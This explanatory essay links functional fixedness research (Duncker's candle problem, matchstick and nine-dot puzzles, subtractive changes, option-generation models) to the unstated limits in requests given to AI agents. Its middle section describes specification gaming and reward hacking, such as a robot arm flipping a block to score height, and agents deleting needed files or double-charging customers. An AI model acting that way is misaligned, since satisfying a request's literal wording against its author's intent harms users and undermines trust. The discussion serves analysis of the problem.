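# Functional Fixedness and the Unwritten Constraints in Human Task Descriptions

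## What a task description leaves out

The candle problem is a test of problem solving that the Gestalt psychologist Karl Duncker published in 1935. The participant has a candle, a book of matches and a box of thumbtacks, and must fix the candle to the wall and light it so that no wax drips onto the table below. The neatest solution is to empty the box, tack it to the wall and stand the candle in it. Many people miss this because they see the box as a container for the tacks and not as a possible shelf. Psychologists call this trouble in seeing that an object can have a use other than its usual one *functional fixedness*.

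Suppose a householder uses the same words to ask a helper to fix a candle to the wall, light it, and keep the wax off the table. This request is a *task description*, meaning the goal and limits that a person states when asking for something to be done. It leaves out limits that nobody writes down, such as not burning down the house, not using the family's passports, and not removing the table's owner to prevent complaints about the wax. If the house burned down, the householder would not agree that the helper had done the job, even if no wax had touched the table.

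An *unwritten constraint* is a limit that a task's writer did not state but would confirm if shown an option that breaks it, such as "do not burn the house down". A *mistaken limit* is one that a solver assumes but the writer would drop, such as "the box is only a container". Neither appears in the task description, so a solver cannot tell them apart by reading it more closely. In the candle problem, a helper who discards every unstated limit will see that the box can be a shelf but may also start a fire, while one who keeps every customary limit will avoid the fire but may never mount the candle.

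The same limit can be an unwritten constraint in one situation and a mistaken assumption in another. Knoblich, Ohlsson and colleagues (1999), in *Constraint Relaxation and Chunk Decomposition in Insight Problem Solving*, give the example of opening a door, which normally carries the constraint of not damaging it. In an emergency, the person outside should perhaps look for an ax instead of a key. They propose that an unfamiliar problem reminds people of an earlier one and so activates the earlier problem's constraints, which may or may not suit the new case. Keeping the door intact is an unwritten constraint when a tenant is locked out on an ordinary evening, but a mistaken one when someone is trapped inside. The task's author would give a different answer in each case if asked whether the door could be damaged, and the solver usually has to act without hearing that answer.

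### Four sets of actions

Some notation makes the two errors easier to keep apart.

- **A** is the set of all feasible actions, everything that the solver could in fact do.
- **K** is the set of stated constraints. It is convenient to count the stated goal among them, so that an action which fails to get the candle onto the wall does not satisfy K. Write A(K) for the actions in A that satisfy everything in K.
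- **C** is the *consideration set*, the few options that came to the author's mind, including any that the author thought of and rejected.
- **E** is the *acceptable set*, the options that the author would accept on seeing them.

The dangerous gap is then A(K) \ E (A(K) without E), the actions that satisfy every stated constraint but that the author would refuse. The missed opportunities are E \ C, the actions that the author would welcome but never thought of. The table below applies both sets to the candle, for a householder who had an ordinary wall bracket in mind. The entries are only guesses about a typical householder.

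| Action | Satisfies K | In C | In E | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screw a bracket to the wall and stand the candle on it | yes | yes | yes | what the author expected |
| Tack the candle straight to the wall | no, the candle does not hold | yes | no | failed attempt |
| Tack the box to the wall as a shelf | yes | no | yes | missed opportunity |
| Fix the candle directly under a curtain | yes | no | no | dangerous gap |
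| Tack up an open passport to catch the wax | yes | no | no | dangerous gap |

K is the only one of the four sets that is written down. A depends on the solver as well as the task, because a helper with more tools, time or reach has more feasible actions. The gap can therefore grow even if the wording of the request stays the same. C is in the author's head, and questioning may recover part of it.

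E is the awkward one because it depends on what the author *would* say on seeing the action. This is harmless for the curtain fire, since everyone knows the answer, but in other cases the author may hesitate or give a different answer at another time. *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), a research agenda for AI safety with more than 100 contributors, lists as an unaddressed problem how to define a person's true goals when preferences are "malleable, constructed, or incomplete". The author also has to see the action's consequences. An author who sees only "candle, wall, no wax on table" will approve the position under the curtain. The notation therefore works best for actions that almost any author would reject as soon as they understood them, which are also the cases that matter most for safety.

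### Why a limit goes unstated

Lawyers and economists have studied this kind of omission in contracts for decades. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) gives the example of a buyer who promises $200 for 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday. The promise does not release the seller if a hurricane wipes out the crop, or the buyer if the peas arrive rotten, although both parties would have wanted it to. The paper's literature survey gives several causes for such gaps. The parties may fail to think of every circumstance, or choose not to put in the effort of finding and drafting further terms. Some terms are hard to describe unambiguously, or a court could not verify them. Other omissions are deliberate, because the parties plan to renegotiate, expect a judge to fill the gap, or one of them prefers to keep a fact private. These reasons for deliberate omission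 matter much more between parties with opposed interests than to someone who wants a candle on a wall.

For ordinary requests it is enough to distinguish three reasons.

**The limit seemed too obvious to say.** The householder assumes that any helper knows about fire, and a warning would sound odd or even insulting. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield emphasize that people can safely leave such things unsaid because law and culture supply implied terms where a contract has none.

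**The limit was too hard to put into words, or would have taken too long.** A householder may know that the candle should hang a safe distance from the curtains but be unable to say what distance is safe, because it depends on draughts, the height of the flame and the fabric. A full statement of the limit might run to pages, even though the job takes two minutes.

A task description may leave out a constraint because its author never imagined anyone violating it. Ludwig Wittgenstein gives the classic case in a note to *Philosophical Investigations*. Someone asks him to show the children a game, he teaches them to gamble with dice, and the other person objects, "I didn't mean that sort of game." Wittgenstein then asks whether the speaker must have thought of excluding dice when giving the order. The natural answer is no, and the objection is still fair. This is why an unwritten constraint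 should be defined by what the author would affirm rather than by what the author was thinking.

This section covers violations the writer did not imagine, because functional fixedness concerns what comes to mind. A person who fails to see that a box can serve as a shelf might also write a request without seeing the appalling ways it could be carried out. In the notation, these actions are in A(K) but in neither E nor C. This explanation of why people omit limits is a hypothesis. Duncker's participants solved problems rather than writing task descriptions, and overlooking a good option is a different failure from neglecting to rule out a bad one. The two failures may share a cause, but the candle problem alone cannot establish that they do.

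A reader also can't tell from an omission alone which of the three reasons explains it. In *Loopholes*, Chung and Fortnow (2014) retell what they call an urban legend among economists. A distrustful economist named Sanford wrote an extremely detailed contract for a new house, but the finished house had a defect, perhaps a leaking roof, that he had forgotten to rule out. He refused to pay and lost in court. The judge accepted that people normally find a leaky roof unacceptable, but reasoned that someone who had specified so much must have considered the roof and decided he could live with a leak. Chung and Fortnow argue that real judges often carry out an "awareness check": before interpreting an omission, they ask whether the author had probably thought of the case. The judge in the legend made this check but reached the wrong answer because the rest of Sanford's contract was so thorough.

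Asking the author afterwards why a requirement was missing may not help much. Once water is coming in, a sound roof seems an obvious requirement, and Sanford could sincerely say it was too obvious to mention, whether or not he had ever thought about roofs. Explaining the omission requires evidence from the time of writing, or an experiment that controls which options the author has in view.

### Agents, objectives and specification gaming

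These omissions are mostly harmless among people, because a human helper wouldn't think of the curtain either, or would balk at using it. This changes when the solver is a machine that finds its options differently.

An *AI agent* is a software system, today usually built around a large language model, that carries out tasks by acting rather than only answering questions. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, catalogue 30 such products, including Claude Code and ChatGPT Agent, and require each to meet four criteria. The system must work with little human oversight. It must pursue high-level objectives by breaking them into steps, which in practice means using a software tool at least three times without step-by-step instructions. It must have write access to a computer so that it can change things. It must also be general enough to adapt to new tasks and handle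 under-specified instructions. By this definition, an agent must be able to act on an incomplete request, but the definition doesn't cover whether it fills the gaps as the request's author would wish.

Everyday requests to agents leave a lot unstated. In *Implicit Intelligence*, Sirdeshmukh and Wetter (2026) built test scenarios around requests such as "Delete old documents to free up space". An agent that deletes the largest old files satisfies K efficiently, but the user would also expect it to spare active projects and anything without a backup. Another request asks the agent to forward an email thread to a new vendor, and the thread contains internal comments on pricing. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter had two independent experts check that each expectation was widely shared, to exclude limits that only one scenario writer would care about. This is a sensible way to approximate E, but it can't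 show why a real user would have left the limit out, because the scenarios have no real users.

The *objective* is what the system is set to achieve. In machine learning, as Rudner and Toner (2021) explain in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, a designer writes an objective function, a mathematical expression that scores how well the system is doing, and training adjusts the system's internal numbers to improve the score. When the score applies to a sequence of actions, researchers call it a reward, and training tries to maximize it. Rudner and Toner distinguish three levels of specification. The ideal specification is what the designer wants, such as a robot that moves a mug from one place to another within a certain time without breaking the mug or anything else. The design specification is the proxy that the designer manages to write down, perhaps a bonus for keeping away from other objects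 and a penalty for slowness or for putting the mug in the wrong place. The revealed specification is what the robot then does.

The ideal specification corresponds roughly to E and the design specification to K. The match is imperfect because a reward ranks actions, while K only permits or excludes them. If anything, ranking makes the problem worse, because the system chooses the highest-scoring permitted action, which may be very strange, rather than a random one. People usually give present-day agents an objective in a sentence rather than in mathematics, and K is then whatever they wrote.

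*Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examined 100 records of people working with coding agents and found that 56% of the initial instructions omitted requirements that later proved necessary. The figure includes omissions of every cause, so it shows that they are common, but not that people failed to imagine the requirements being violated. The paper usefully distinguishes what a user knows but does not express from what a user does not know. In its running example, an online checkout keeps timing out and the user asks for a module that retries the payment. The request logs show that a timed-out payment has usually gone through and only the confirmation was lost, so a plain retry charges the customer twice.

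The shop owner failed to imagine the double charge because they lacked a fact. The householder with the candle already knows what a flame does to a curtain. An author can therefore fail to imagine a violation either through ignorance or by not putting known facts together, and only the second resembles functional fixedness. The remedies probably differ too, since better information would help the shop owner, but the householder would need a prompt to think of curtains.

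*Specification gaming* is usually defined as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome" (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, *Specification gaming*, 2020). In the notation, the solver has taken an action from A(K) \ E. In one of their examples, a simulated robot arm was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. Its reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face, and the arm turned the red block upside down instead of stacking it. Specification gaming need not involve cheating, although the word "gaming" suggests it. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (2026) points out that reward hacking, a closely related term, requires neither deception nor any intent to evade evaluation. A search for high scores is enough, provided that the task description leaves an unintended high-scoring action open.

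Krakovna and colleagues also come close to the hypothesis about unimagined violations. They write that designers rely on assumptions about the world in which a system will act, and that these are likely to be details that "simply never occurred to the designer". Their judgement deserves some weight because they had collected about 60 cases, but they did not measure what the designers had in mind.

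Krakovna and colleagues compare the flipped block with a more welcome surprise, Move 37, which AlphaGo played against the Go champion Lee Sedol. The move astonished human experts before it proved pivotal. Both moves lay outside what people had considered. Krakovna and colleagues place them at opposite ends of a spectrum but say they have no objective way to distinguish such solutions. Go is the easy case because its rules state every limit that matters and any legal way of winning is acceptable, so a surprising way to win can only be an opportunity people missed. A request about a candle, a folder of documents or a checkout page has no such rulebook. A solver that searches beyond the options the request's writer considered can find both the shelf and the curtain, and both satisfy the request as written.

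## Functional fixedness and the limits people add to problems

Most people who try to mount the candle search far less widely than that. To find out what narrows their search, Duncker gave two groups the task, which psychologists usually call the box problem. In his version, participants had to fix three small candles side by side to a door, and the objects on the table included three cardboard boxes. The boxes were empty for one group and held candles, matches and tacks for the other. All seven people with empty boxes used them as shelves, but only three of the seven with full boxes did.

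Duncker's groups of seven people were very small. In a doctoral thesis reviewing the early research, *Dissipation of Functional Fixedness by Means of Conceptual Grouping Tasks*, Terborg (1968) adds that Duncker had not kept his two conditions fully separate and had reported no tests of statistical significance. Robert Adamson therefore repeated three of Duncker's five problems in 1952 with larger groups and tighter controls. In the box problem, 24 of the 28 people (86%) who received empty boxes solved it within 20 minutes, compared with 12 of the 29 (41%) who received full ones.

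In Adamson's comparison, functional fixedness is the difference between two success rates. Let p₀ be the share of people who solve a problem when nothing has drawn attention to the object's usual function, and p₁ the share who solve it after seeing or using the object in that function, which psychologists call *preutilization*. The difference, p₀ − p₁, was 44 percentage points in Adamson's experiment. When nearly everyone eventually succeeds, researchers instead measure how much longer people take after preutilization. Four of Adamson's participants failed even with empty boxes, and their failure doesn't count as fixedness on this measure, although they too didn't see that a box could serve as a shelf.

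Sam Glucksberg later asked people to recall the objects in the box problem. According to Terborg's review, those who had solved it tended to list "box" separately and early, while those who had failed often wrote "a box of tacks". The people who failed seem to have seen the box as packaging, and so not as something they could use.

People also find new uses more easily for some objects than for others. Kroneisen, Kriechbaumer and colleagues (2020), in *How can I use it?*, gave 37 psychology students 30 seconds to think of uses for each of 32 objects. The students produced 3.89 ideas on average for objects that earlier raters had judged versatile, such as a bed sheet, and 2.97 for those judged to have one purpose, such as a desktop. A box is fairly versatile by this standard, yet putting a few tacks in it can keep more than half of a group of adults from noticing one of its uses.

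### Repeated methods and copied examples

Functional fixedness is easy to confuse with the *Einstellung* effect (German for a mental set), the tendency to repeat a practised method when a shorter one would do. Abraham Luchins demonstrated this effect in 1942 with problems about measuring water. In one problem, the solver has jars that hold 21, 127 and 3 units and must measure out 100. This can be done by filling the largest jar, then pouring off 21 units once and 3 units twice. After five problems of this kind, participants had to measure 18 units with jars of 15, 39 and 3. The practised method still works, since 39 − 15 − 3 − 3 = 18, but so does adding 15 and 3. Most of the practised participants used the longer method, while virtually everyone in a group without the practice used the shorter one.

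Luchins also included a problem that the long method could not solve. Under ordinary conditions, 58% of a group of schoolchildren failed it. He then gave the series to 98 children as a speed test, telling them that it would affect their grades, while the experimenters remarked on how slow they were. This time 97% failed. People often write requests under time pressure too, though the conditions Luchins imposed were much harsher than those of a busy afternoon at work.

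Participants in the jar experiments know every operation they need and can use each jar simply as a jar. They carry over a practised sequence of steps from earlier problems. The box problem involves no such sequence, and is difficult because participants have to see what else a single object could be.

*Design fixation* means copying features from an example into a new design. Ibáñez de Aldecoa, de Wit and Tebbich (2021), in *Can Habits Impede Creativity by Inducing Fixation?*, describe a general pattern in which people who know one solution to a problem tend to reproduce parts of it in the solutions they think of next. David Jansson and Steven Smith named the effect in 1991. In one of their experiments, designers had to invent a spill-proof coffee cup, and the instructions ruled out straws and mouthpieces. Designers who first saw a sample cup with a straw put straws into their own designs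 more often than those who saw no sample. Writing down unwritten constraints may therefore not be enough, because an example can lead people to violate a constraint even when the instructions state it.

### Recent use or knowledge of purpose

Psychologists have explained functional fixedness in two main ways. One is that recently seeing or handling an object in one role strengthens the link between the object and that role, which makes other roles harder to think of. The other is that people understand a manufactured object by what its maker meant it for, and filling a box with tacks draws attention to its purpose as a container. Gruber, Zuberbühler and colleagues (2015) draw the same distinction in *Apes have culture but may not know that they do*, pointing out that a person or an ape could associate an object with a function without representing anyone as having intended it.

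The distinction matters for task descriptions because the two explanations differ on who would be affected and for how long. If recent use causes the restriction, an author's view of a task depends on what they did that morning and may widen by the next day. If knowledge of an object's purpose causes it, every competent adult has the restriction permanently, and most have the same one.

In 1951, Herbert Birch and Herbert Rabinowitz obtained the clearest early evidence that recent use of an object can cause functional fixedness. They used the two-string problem, in which two cords hang too far apart for a person to reach both at once, and the solution is to tie a weight to one and set it swinging. The available objects included an electrical switch and a relay. Terborg reports that people who had just worked with the relay tended to choose the switch as their weight, and vice versa. People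 who had worked with neither chose each equally often. Both objects were made for electrical circuits, so knowledge of their purpose alone would not explain the preference. Adamson and Donald Taylor later found that fixedness produced in the laboratory fades with time, which also fits an explanation based on recent use.

Long habit seems to have a similar effect, though the evidence is patchier. Ibáñez de Aldecoa and colleagues asked 85 students for unusual uses of six objects, ranging from a cup and a pencil to a bamboo tea whisk and an ancient medical instrument that almost none of them had ever used. Familiar objects drew more ideas, but these fell into a smaller share of the possible kinds of use. The students also took a test of how much they rely on habit, in which they had to stop making a learned response once it no longer earned points. Their scores did not predict how they did on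 the candle problem. A sample of 85 could miss a modest relationship, but the result does not support the idea that people fail the candle problem because they generally rely on habit.

German and Defeyter (2000), in *Immunity to functional fixedness in young children*, told 60 children about Bobo, a toy bear who could not reach a toy lion on a high shelf. Bobo had some building blocks, a few irrelevant objects and a wooden box. A tower of all the blocks was too short, but a tower on top of the upturned box was tall enough. Half the children first saw the box with the other objects inside it, and half saw it empty beside the objects. The table gives the share of children who used the box and the average time those children took.

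| Age | Box shown full | Box shown empty |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 60%, 45 seconds | 80%, 56 seconds |
| 6 | 60%, 114 seconds | 90%, 51 seconds |
| 7 | 40%, 115 seconds | 89%, 29 seconds |

Older children were faster with the empty box, but with the full box the five-year-olds were faster than the seven-year-olds. Each cell of the table represents only about ten children, but German and Defeyter also report a replication with 100 children. In the replication, 64% of the five-year-olds used the box when it was full and 65% when it was empty, compared with 18% and 89% of the seven-year-olds.

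The children given the full box had just seen it in use. If recent use were enough to cause fixedness at any age, the five-year-olds should have slowed down too. German and Defeyter prefer an explanation based on how children think about function. They cite studies in which children hear about an object that one person made to trap bugs and another now uses to collect raindrops. Adults mostly say that the object is *for* trapping bugs. In one of the studies, adults chose the original purpose 86% of the time and four-year-olds 61%. In another, five-year-olds chose the two uses equally often. A child who counts any deliberate use as an object's function has less to set aside when the task requires using the box as a step.

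German and Defeyter acknowledge a simpler possibility, that five-year-olds may not know boxes are typically containers and so have no fixed idea to overcome. They consider this unlikely because much younger children in other studies could demonstrate what spoons and brushes are for, but those studies did not include boxes.

*One Function One Tool?* (Tran, Esseily and colleagues, 2021) reviews experiments in which three-year-olds watched an adult use a new tool for one job, then chose that tool again for a similar job but avoided it for a different one. Children therefore link tools to particular jobs about three years before they show functional fixedness, which the review dates to around age six. Knowing an object's proper use evidently doesn't stop a young child from using it another way when necessary.

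The five-year-olds' success should not be taken to mean that young children are generally inventive. In *Comparing the Performances of Apes (Gorilla gorilla, Pan troglodytes, Pongo pygmaeus)*, Hanus, Mendes and colleagues (2011) gave children a narrow tube with a peanut at the bottom, which could be retrieved by pouring in water until the peanut floated up. Only 8% of the four-year-olds thought of using water, compared with 58% of the eight-year-olds.

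If knowledge of purpose causes fixedness, one might expect less of it among people who grow up with few specialised tools. *Functional Fixedness in a Technologically Sparse Culture* tested this among the Shuar of Ecuadorian Amazonia. The participants, adolescents with an average age of 16, solved problems less efficiently after a demonstration of the object's usual function, so fixedness evidently doesn't require growing up with many specialised tools. The paper interprets the finding as a sign that people everywhere may organise their ideas of artifacts around what these were designed for. That is possible, but the demonstration came shortly before the test, and recent use would also produce this result. One society is also limited evidence for a claim about all societies.

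Studying chimpanzees separates the two explanations better, since hardly anyone thinks they have ideas about a manufacturer's intentions. In *Functional fixedness in chimpanzees* (Ebel, Völter and colleagues, 2024), eight chimpanzees used a hose to drink juice from a container on five occasions, while eight others only explored the hose with the container empty. Each animal then had to get a food pellet out of a tube with obstructions near its ends. A stick was too stiff and a string too limp, so the hose was the right tool. All eight inexperienced chimpanzees eventually solved the problem, compared with five of the eight that had drunk through the hose. That difference could easily be chance in groups of this size, but the experienced animals were also reliably slower. They touched the hose just as soon as the others and often sucked on it, although it was dry, but they were slow to pull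 it out and try it on the tube.

The experienced group was still slower in a third session, nine months later. Ebel and colleagues infer that the animals had formed a lasting idea of what the hose was for. But the same animals had already encountered the tube in two earlier sessions, and the control group had succeeded more often, so some of the later gap may reflect practice. Ebel and colleagues also offer a simpler explanation, that seeing the hose triggers sucking, which gets in the way of pushing, and they add that the same may happen in people. A companion experiment, in which chimpanzees only watched another animal drink through a straw, gave tentative results because almost none of them could do the task.

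On this evidence, an association formed through use is enough to slow down even a solver with no notion of design. It doesn't seem to be enough in human five-year-olds, so something else must change at around six, and the best candidate is a firmer idea of what objects are for. Neither cause explains every failure, though. Munoz Rubke et al. (2018) trace fixedness to misleading knowledge of an object's function, and find that it blocks people in simple puzzles but plays no part in harder ones. People presumably get stuck on difficult problems for many other reasons.

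### Rules that nobody gave

People who fail the box problem misjudge how an object can be used. People also fail many puzzles that have no object to misjudge, because they follow a rule that isn't in the instructions. Stellan Ohlsson proposed a general account of such failures in 1992, and Knoblich and colleagues derived testable predictions from it.

According to Knoblich and colleagues, understanding a problem includes knowing what would count as a solution, and this knowledge takes the form of constraints. If constraints carried over from an earlier problem, such as keeping the door intact, exclude every real solution, the solver tries what is left, runs out of ideas and reaches an *impasse*, not knowing what to do next. In their view, insight comes when the mind, without deciding to, responds to repeated failure by relaxing one of the constraints, which expands the range of possible solutions.

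Constraints differ in how readily they give way. Knoblich and colleagues propose that the probability of relaxing a constraint falls as its *scope* rises, where scope means how much of the person's picture of the problem would have to change. They tested this with false equations in Roman numerals made of matchsticks. The solver must make the equation true by moving a single stick, and may not throw the stick away. Ordinary arithmetic supplies three further rules that the instructions do not contain:

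- A number cannot change unless something else in the equation changes to compensate. This has the narrowest scope, since it concerns one numeral.
- A plus, minus or equals sign cannot simply turn into another sign.
- An equation should express a calculation, so a statement of the form X = X is pointless. This has the widest scope, since it concerns the equation as a whole.

Every puzzle in the set breaks at least one of these rules. Knoblich and colleagues also expected puzzles to be harder when the solver has to break up a symbol that people see as a single unit, such as the X in XI, whose two strokes mean nothing separately. In the first experiment, 20 students at the University of Hamburg had up to five minutes for each puzzle and then worked on a second set of the same types. The table shows one example of each type and the median time in seconds.

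| Puzzle | Solution | What the solver must give up | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VI = VII + I | VII = VI + I | fixed numbers | 40 | 33 |
| I = II + II | I = III − II | fixed numbers and signs | 155 | 38 |
| III = III + III | III = III = III | fixed signs, and equations as calculations | 300 | 10 |
| XI = III + III | VI = III + III | fixed numbers, and X as one unit | 140 | 42 |

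The first three rows follow the predicted order. Knoblich and colleagues recorded 300 seconds for anyone who ran out of time, so a median of 300 means fewer than half of the students turned the plus sign into a second equals sign. The same was true of 38 people in Munich who tried other puzzles of this type. The puzzle with the X was easier, and 75% of the Hamburg students solved it at the first attempt. Each solution takes a single move and the participants all knew their Roman numerals, so lack of skill is a poor explanation for these differences.

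The large improvement on the second set fits the idea that a constraint, once relaxed, stays relaxed. But it is weaker evidence than it looks, because the experimenters told students the answer whenever time ran out. A student who has just seen a plus sign become an equals sign can repeat the change in ten seconds without any insight.

The experiment also does not show what the unsuccessful students were thinking. Some may never have thought of III = III = III. Others may have thought of it but decided that the experimenter wouldn't accept it as a proper sum, which is a reasonable but wrong guess about an unwritten constraint. In the notation of the previous section, the solution was in the experimenter's acceptable set E, and a student could miss it by having a narrow consideration set or by misjudging E. Solution times do not show which of these happened, so they do not show whether a student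 needed to be given the idea or told that it was allowed.

### The nine dots

The nine-dot puzzle is the most famous example of people adding a rule to a problem. The solver must connect nine dots, arranged in a three-by-three square, with four straight lines and without lifting the pen. The solution requires lines that extend past the edge of the square and turn where there is no dot. Hardly anyone finds it unaided, and the classical explanation is that people treat the outline of the square as a boundary, although nobody told them to.

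Robert Weisberg and Joseph Alba tested this explanation in 1981 by telling participants, after several failed attempts, that they had to draw lines outside the square. Only about a fifth then solved the puzzle, which suggests that the imagined boundary was not the whole difficulty. Weisberg and Alba concluded that "fixation" explained very little and that people needed detailed knowledge of how to solve problems of this kind.

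Terborg had earlier found something similar with objects. He gave 100 male students a circuit to complete with wires that were slightly too short, so they had to bridge the gap with the metal blade of a screwdriver. Practising beforehand by sorting objects according to unusual uses unrelated to electricity did not help. Students whose practice included conducting electricity did better, as expected, but the difference was not statistically significant. Encouraging people to think unconventionally seems to help little if they don't know which assumption is holding them back.

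Trina Kershaw and Ohlsson replied to the nine-dot objection in 2004 by arguing that the puzzle has several sources of difficulty, so removing one should have only a small effect. The dots look like a closed figure. People who have joined dots since childhood expect a line to turn at a dot, but the solution needs turns where there is no dot. There are also many possible lines, and a solver has to plan several ahead.

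A hint can remove a real obstacle and still disappoint an experimenter, because other obstacles keep the solution rate low. Suppose, for illustration, that a puzzle has three independent obstacles and that one person in four overcomes each of them. Then about 1.6% of people solve it (1/4 × 1/4 × 1/4). A hint that completely removes one obstacle raises this to only about 6%. Removing a second obstacle raises it to 25%.

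Other puzzles fit the pattern. *Insight and Search in Katona's Five-Square Problem*, a study of 168 people, found that separate hints had little effect on solution rates, whether they narrowed the initial search or helped people see the problem differently. But the argument can be used to explain away almost any failed hint, because there could always be another obstacle. To test it, researchers have to name the obstacles in advance and predict that help with several of them will do much more than help with one. Kershaw and Ohlsson did name the obstacles, and ran three experiments on them.

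The disagreement is partly about whether insight is a special process. Macchi (2025) describes later work by Jessica Fleck and Weisberg, who had people think aloud while they solved insight problems. Talking did not lower their success rate, and the transcripts showed a mixture of methods with no sharp line between analysis and insight. These results suggest that not every solution comes from suddenly dropping a hidden rule, but they are compatible with hidden rules, which a person could also discover by working through the possibilities step by step.

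For task descriptions, the practical lesson of the nine-dot problem is that removing a limit does not show people what they can do without it. Four-fifths of Weisberg and Alba's participants knew they could draw outside the square but still could not solve the puzzle. People who write requests may well have the same trouble in reverse, agreeing that a helper might do something terrible without being able to think of what.

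### Changes that take something away

Experimenters choose puzzles like these because people get them wrong. In *People systematically overlook subtractive changes* (*Nature*, 2021), Gabrielle Adams and colleagues looked for a restriction in more ordinary tasks. Their eight experiments tested whether people who want to improve something are as likely to think of removing a part as of adding one.

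In the best-known experiment, participants received a Lego structure whose roof rested on a single block at one corner, above a small figure. They had to alter the structure so that the roof could hold a heavy brick. They earned a dollar for succeeding, minus ten cents for each piece they added. The best solution was to remove the single block and let the roof sit on the layer beneath, which cost nothing. Of the participants who received only these instructions, 41% removed the block. Among those also told that removing pieces was free, 61% did.

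The original instructions did not rule out removal, and the extra sentence did not change the rules or the payment. Adams and colleagues conclude that people search first for things to add and stop when they find an addition that works, so they often don't think of subtracting.

Another possible explanation is that participants thought of removing the block but assumed that the experimenters wanted their structure left intact, in which case the extra sentence gave them permission. Such an assumption is often sound, since someone who asks for comments on an essay, for example, may not want it cut in half. But other experiments in the series make this explanation less plausible as a complete account. Participants were more likely to find the better, subtractive answer after several attempts at a type of task than after one, and less likely when they had to do something else at the same time.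 Practice and distraction could well change which solutions occur to people, but there is little reason to expect them to change what people believe they are allowed to do.

Adams and colleagues extend the finding to a whole class of actions, which people overlooked in tasks that needed no special knowledge. Duncker's participants had overlooked one use of one object, and Knoblich's had overlooked certain moves in an artificial game. The restriction was far from absolute, since two in five participants removed the block without a reminder. A restriction of this kind would make an author's omissions probabilistic, so some writers would think to say "don't delete anything" and others would not.

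### From solvers to authors

In all these experiments, the person who set the task saw options that the participants missed. Duncker knew about the shelf, and Adams knew about the removable block. With task descriptions, the concern is instead that the person who sets the task may miss options that the solver sees.

A small change to the candle problem shows how functional fixedness could also lead someone to leave a constraint out of a request. Suppose the tack box is an heirloom. A householder who sees it only as a container for tacks will not think of anyone driving tacks through it, and so will not write "don't damage the box". A helper who sees that the box could be a shelf then ruins it by tacking it to the wall, while following the request exactly. If the box were cheap cardboard, the householder would only have missed a neat solution. The householder's thinking is the same in both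 cases, and the value of the box determines here whether the overlooked action is a missed opportunity or a danger.

Extending these findings from solving problems to writing requests is an inference. People who write requests might do worse than the people in these experiments. If Knoblich and colleagues are right, people drop assumed constraints after failing repeatedly. A participant who is stuck on the nine-dot problem for ten minutes knows that something is wrong, but a request with a missing limit reads perfectly well, so its writer gets no such signal until someone has carried it out. Writers might also do better, because they know what they value. A person who is fond of a box may protect it with a general phrase such as "be careful with my things" without picturing any particular accident.

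A fairly simple experiment could decide between these possibilities. It would show people the heirloom box either full of tacks or empty, ask them to write instructions for a helper, and count how many people include a limit that protects the box. It would then show everyone the shelf solution and ask whether they accept it, to confirm that people who left the limit out still held it. If fixedness causes omissions, people who saw the full box should leave the limit out more often than people who saw the empty one, but reject the shelf solution just as firmly.

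## Which options come to mind

The heirloom experiment uses a full box to keep one action out of a writer's mind, but almost every other action never comes to mind anyway. *Value-guided choice sets support efficient planning* (Phillips, Morris and Cushman, 2018) illustrates this with Sally, a psychology student who wants lunch. Hundreds of restaurants are within a moderate walk of the researchers' workplace, and thousands are within a short taxi ride. Sally could also grow her own crops, catch a wild animal or steal from the communal refrigerator. She doesn't have time to compare all of these, so she thinks of perhaps two Mexican chains and picks one.

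Kalis, Kaiser and Mojzisch (2013), in *Why we should talk about option generation in decision-making research*, define an option as a mental representation of an action that the person treats as a candidate for choice. Options therefore differ from possibilities. A tourist who plans to visit the Rijksmuseum tomorrow, not knowing that it will be closed, has an option that is impossible, so the consideration set C can include actions outside the feasible set A. Buying seven cans of tomatoes is possible on most days but is hardly ever an option. Idly imagining something doesn't make it an option. A householder might worry about fire in general without ever treating "fix the candle under the curtain" as a candidate, and most research on this subject measures candidates rather than such worries.

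### Drawing a few candidates

Morris, Phillips and colleagues (2021), in *Generating options and choosing between them rely on distinct forms of value*, propose that people narrow down their options using two estimates of how good an action is. A *cached value* is a stored estimate of how good the action has usually been. Serving steak, for example, can have a high cached value because it went well at many past dinners, even if tonight's guest is a vegetarian. A *context-specific value* comes from working out what the action would lead to now, which is more accurate but takes time. Morris and colleagues suggest that people use the two estimates one after the other, whereas neuroscientists had usually treated them as competing for control of behaviour.

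A person in situation s can take any of N actions. Each action a has a cached value, v(a), and a value in the present situation, v(a, s). The model has three steps.

1. The person draws k actions, each with a probability proportional to v(a). These form the consideration set.
2. The person works out v(a, s) for each of the k actions.
3. The person chooses one of the k, with a probability proportional to v(a, s).

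If the person considers steak for the vegetarian guest, they can still reject it in step 3. But however careful they are in that step, they can't choose lentil curry if it never entered the set.

Probabilities proportional to value make sense only when the values are positive. Phillips, Morris and Cushman had earlier used a version that also works for negative ones, in which the chance that a given draw produces action a is

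P(a) = e^(βv(a)) / Σ e^(βv(b)),

where the sum runs over all the actions b. The number β sets how strongly past value guides the draw. At β = 0 every action is equally likely. At β = 1, an action whose cached value is five points below another's is about 148 times less likely to come up (e⁵ ≈ 148). No action ever has a probability of exactly zero, so on this model bad options are rare but not unthinkable.

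Morris and colleagues ran a simulation to find out when this way of deciding is beneficial. Each simulated agent had 1,000 possible actions and 1,025 units of time. Looking up a cached value took no time, working out one action's present value took one unit, and carrying out an action took 25. An agent that evaluated every action could act only once, though it would take the best action available. An agent that followed its cached values could act 41 times (1,025 ÷ 25) but would often choose poorly. An agent that evaluated five candidates each time would use 30 units per decision and could act about 34 times.

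The best set size depended on the correlation between cached and present values. When the correlation was perfect, habit alone earned the most. At the lower correlations Morris and colleagues tried (0.25, 0.5 and 0.75), the best sets held between 2 and 12 actions. Sets built from cached values also did far better than random sets. The simulated agents always took the k actions with the highest cached values, whereas the model draws them by chance, so even an agent with 12 candidates ignored the same 988 actions at every decision.

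Short lists are not always best. With only 20 possible actions, each slow to carry out, evaluating all of them did nearly as well. Where actions were quick and cached values reliable, habit alone did best. Morris and colleagues also excluded once-in-a-lifetime decisions, such as where to go to college. And the agents carried out their own choices, so a terrible action they hadn't considered could not hurt them, though it could hurt someone who gives instructions to a helper.

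### Dinner after dental surgery

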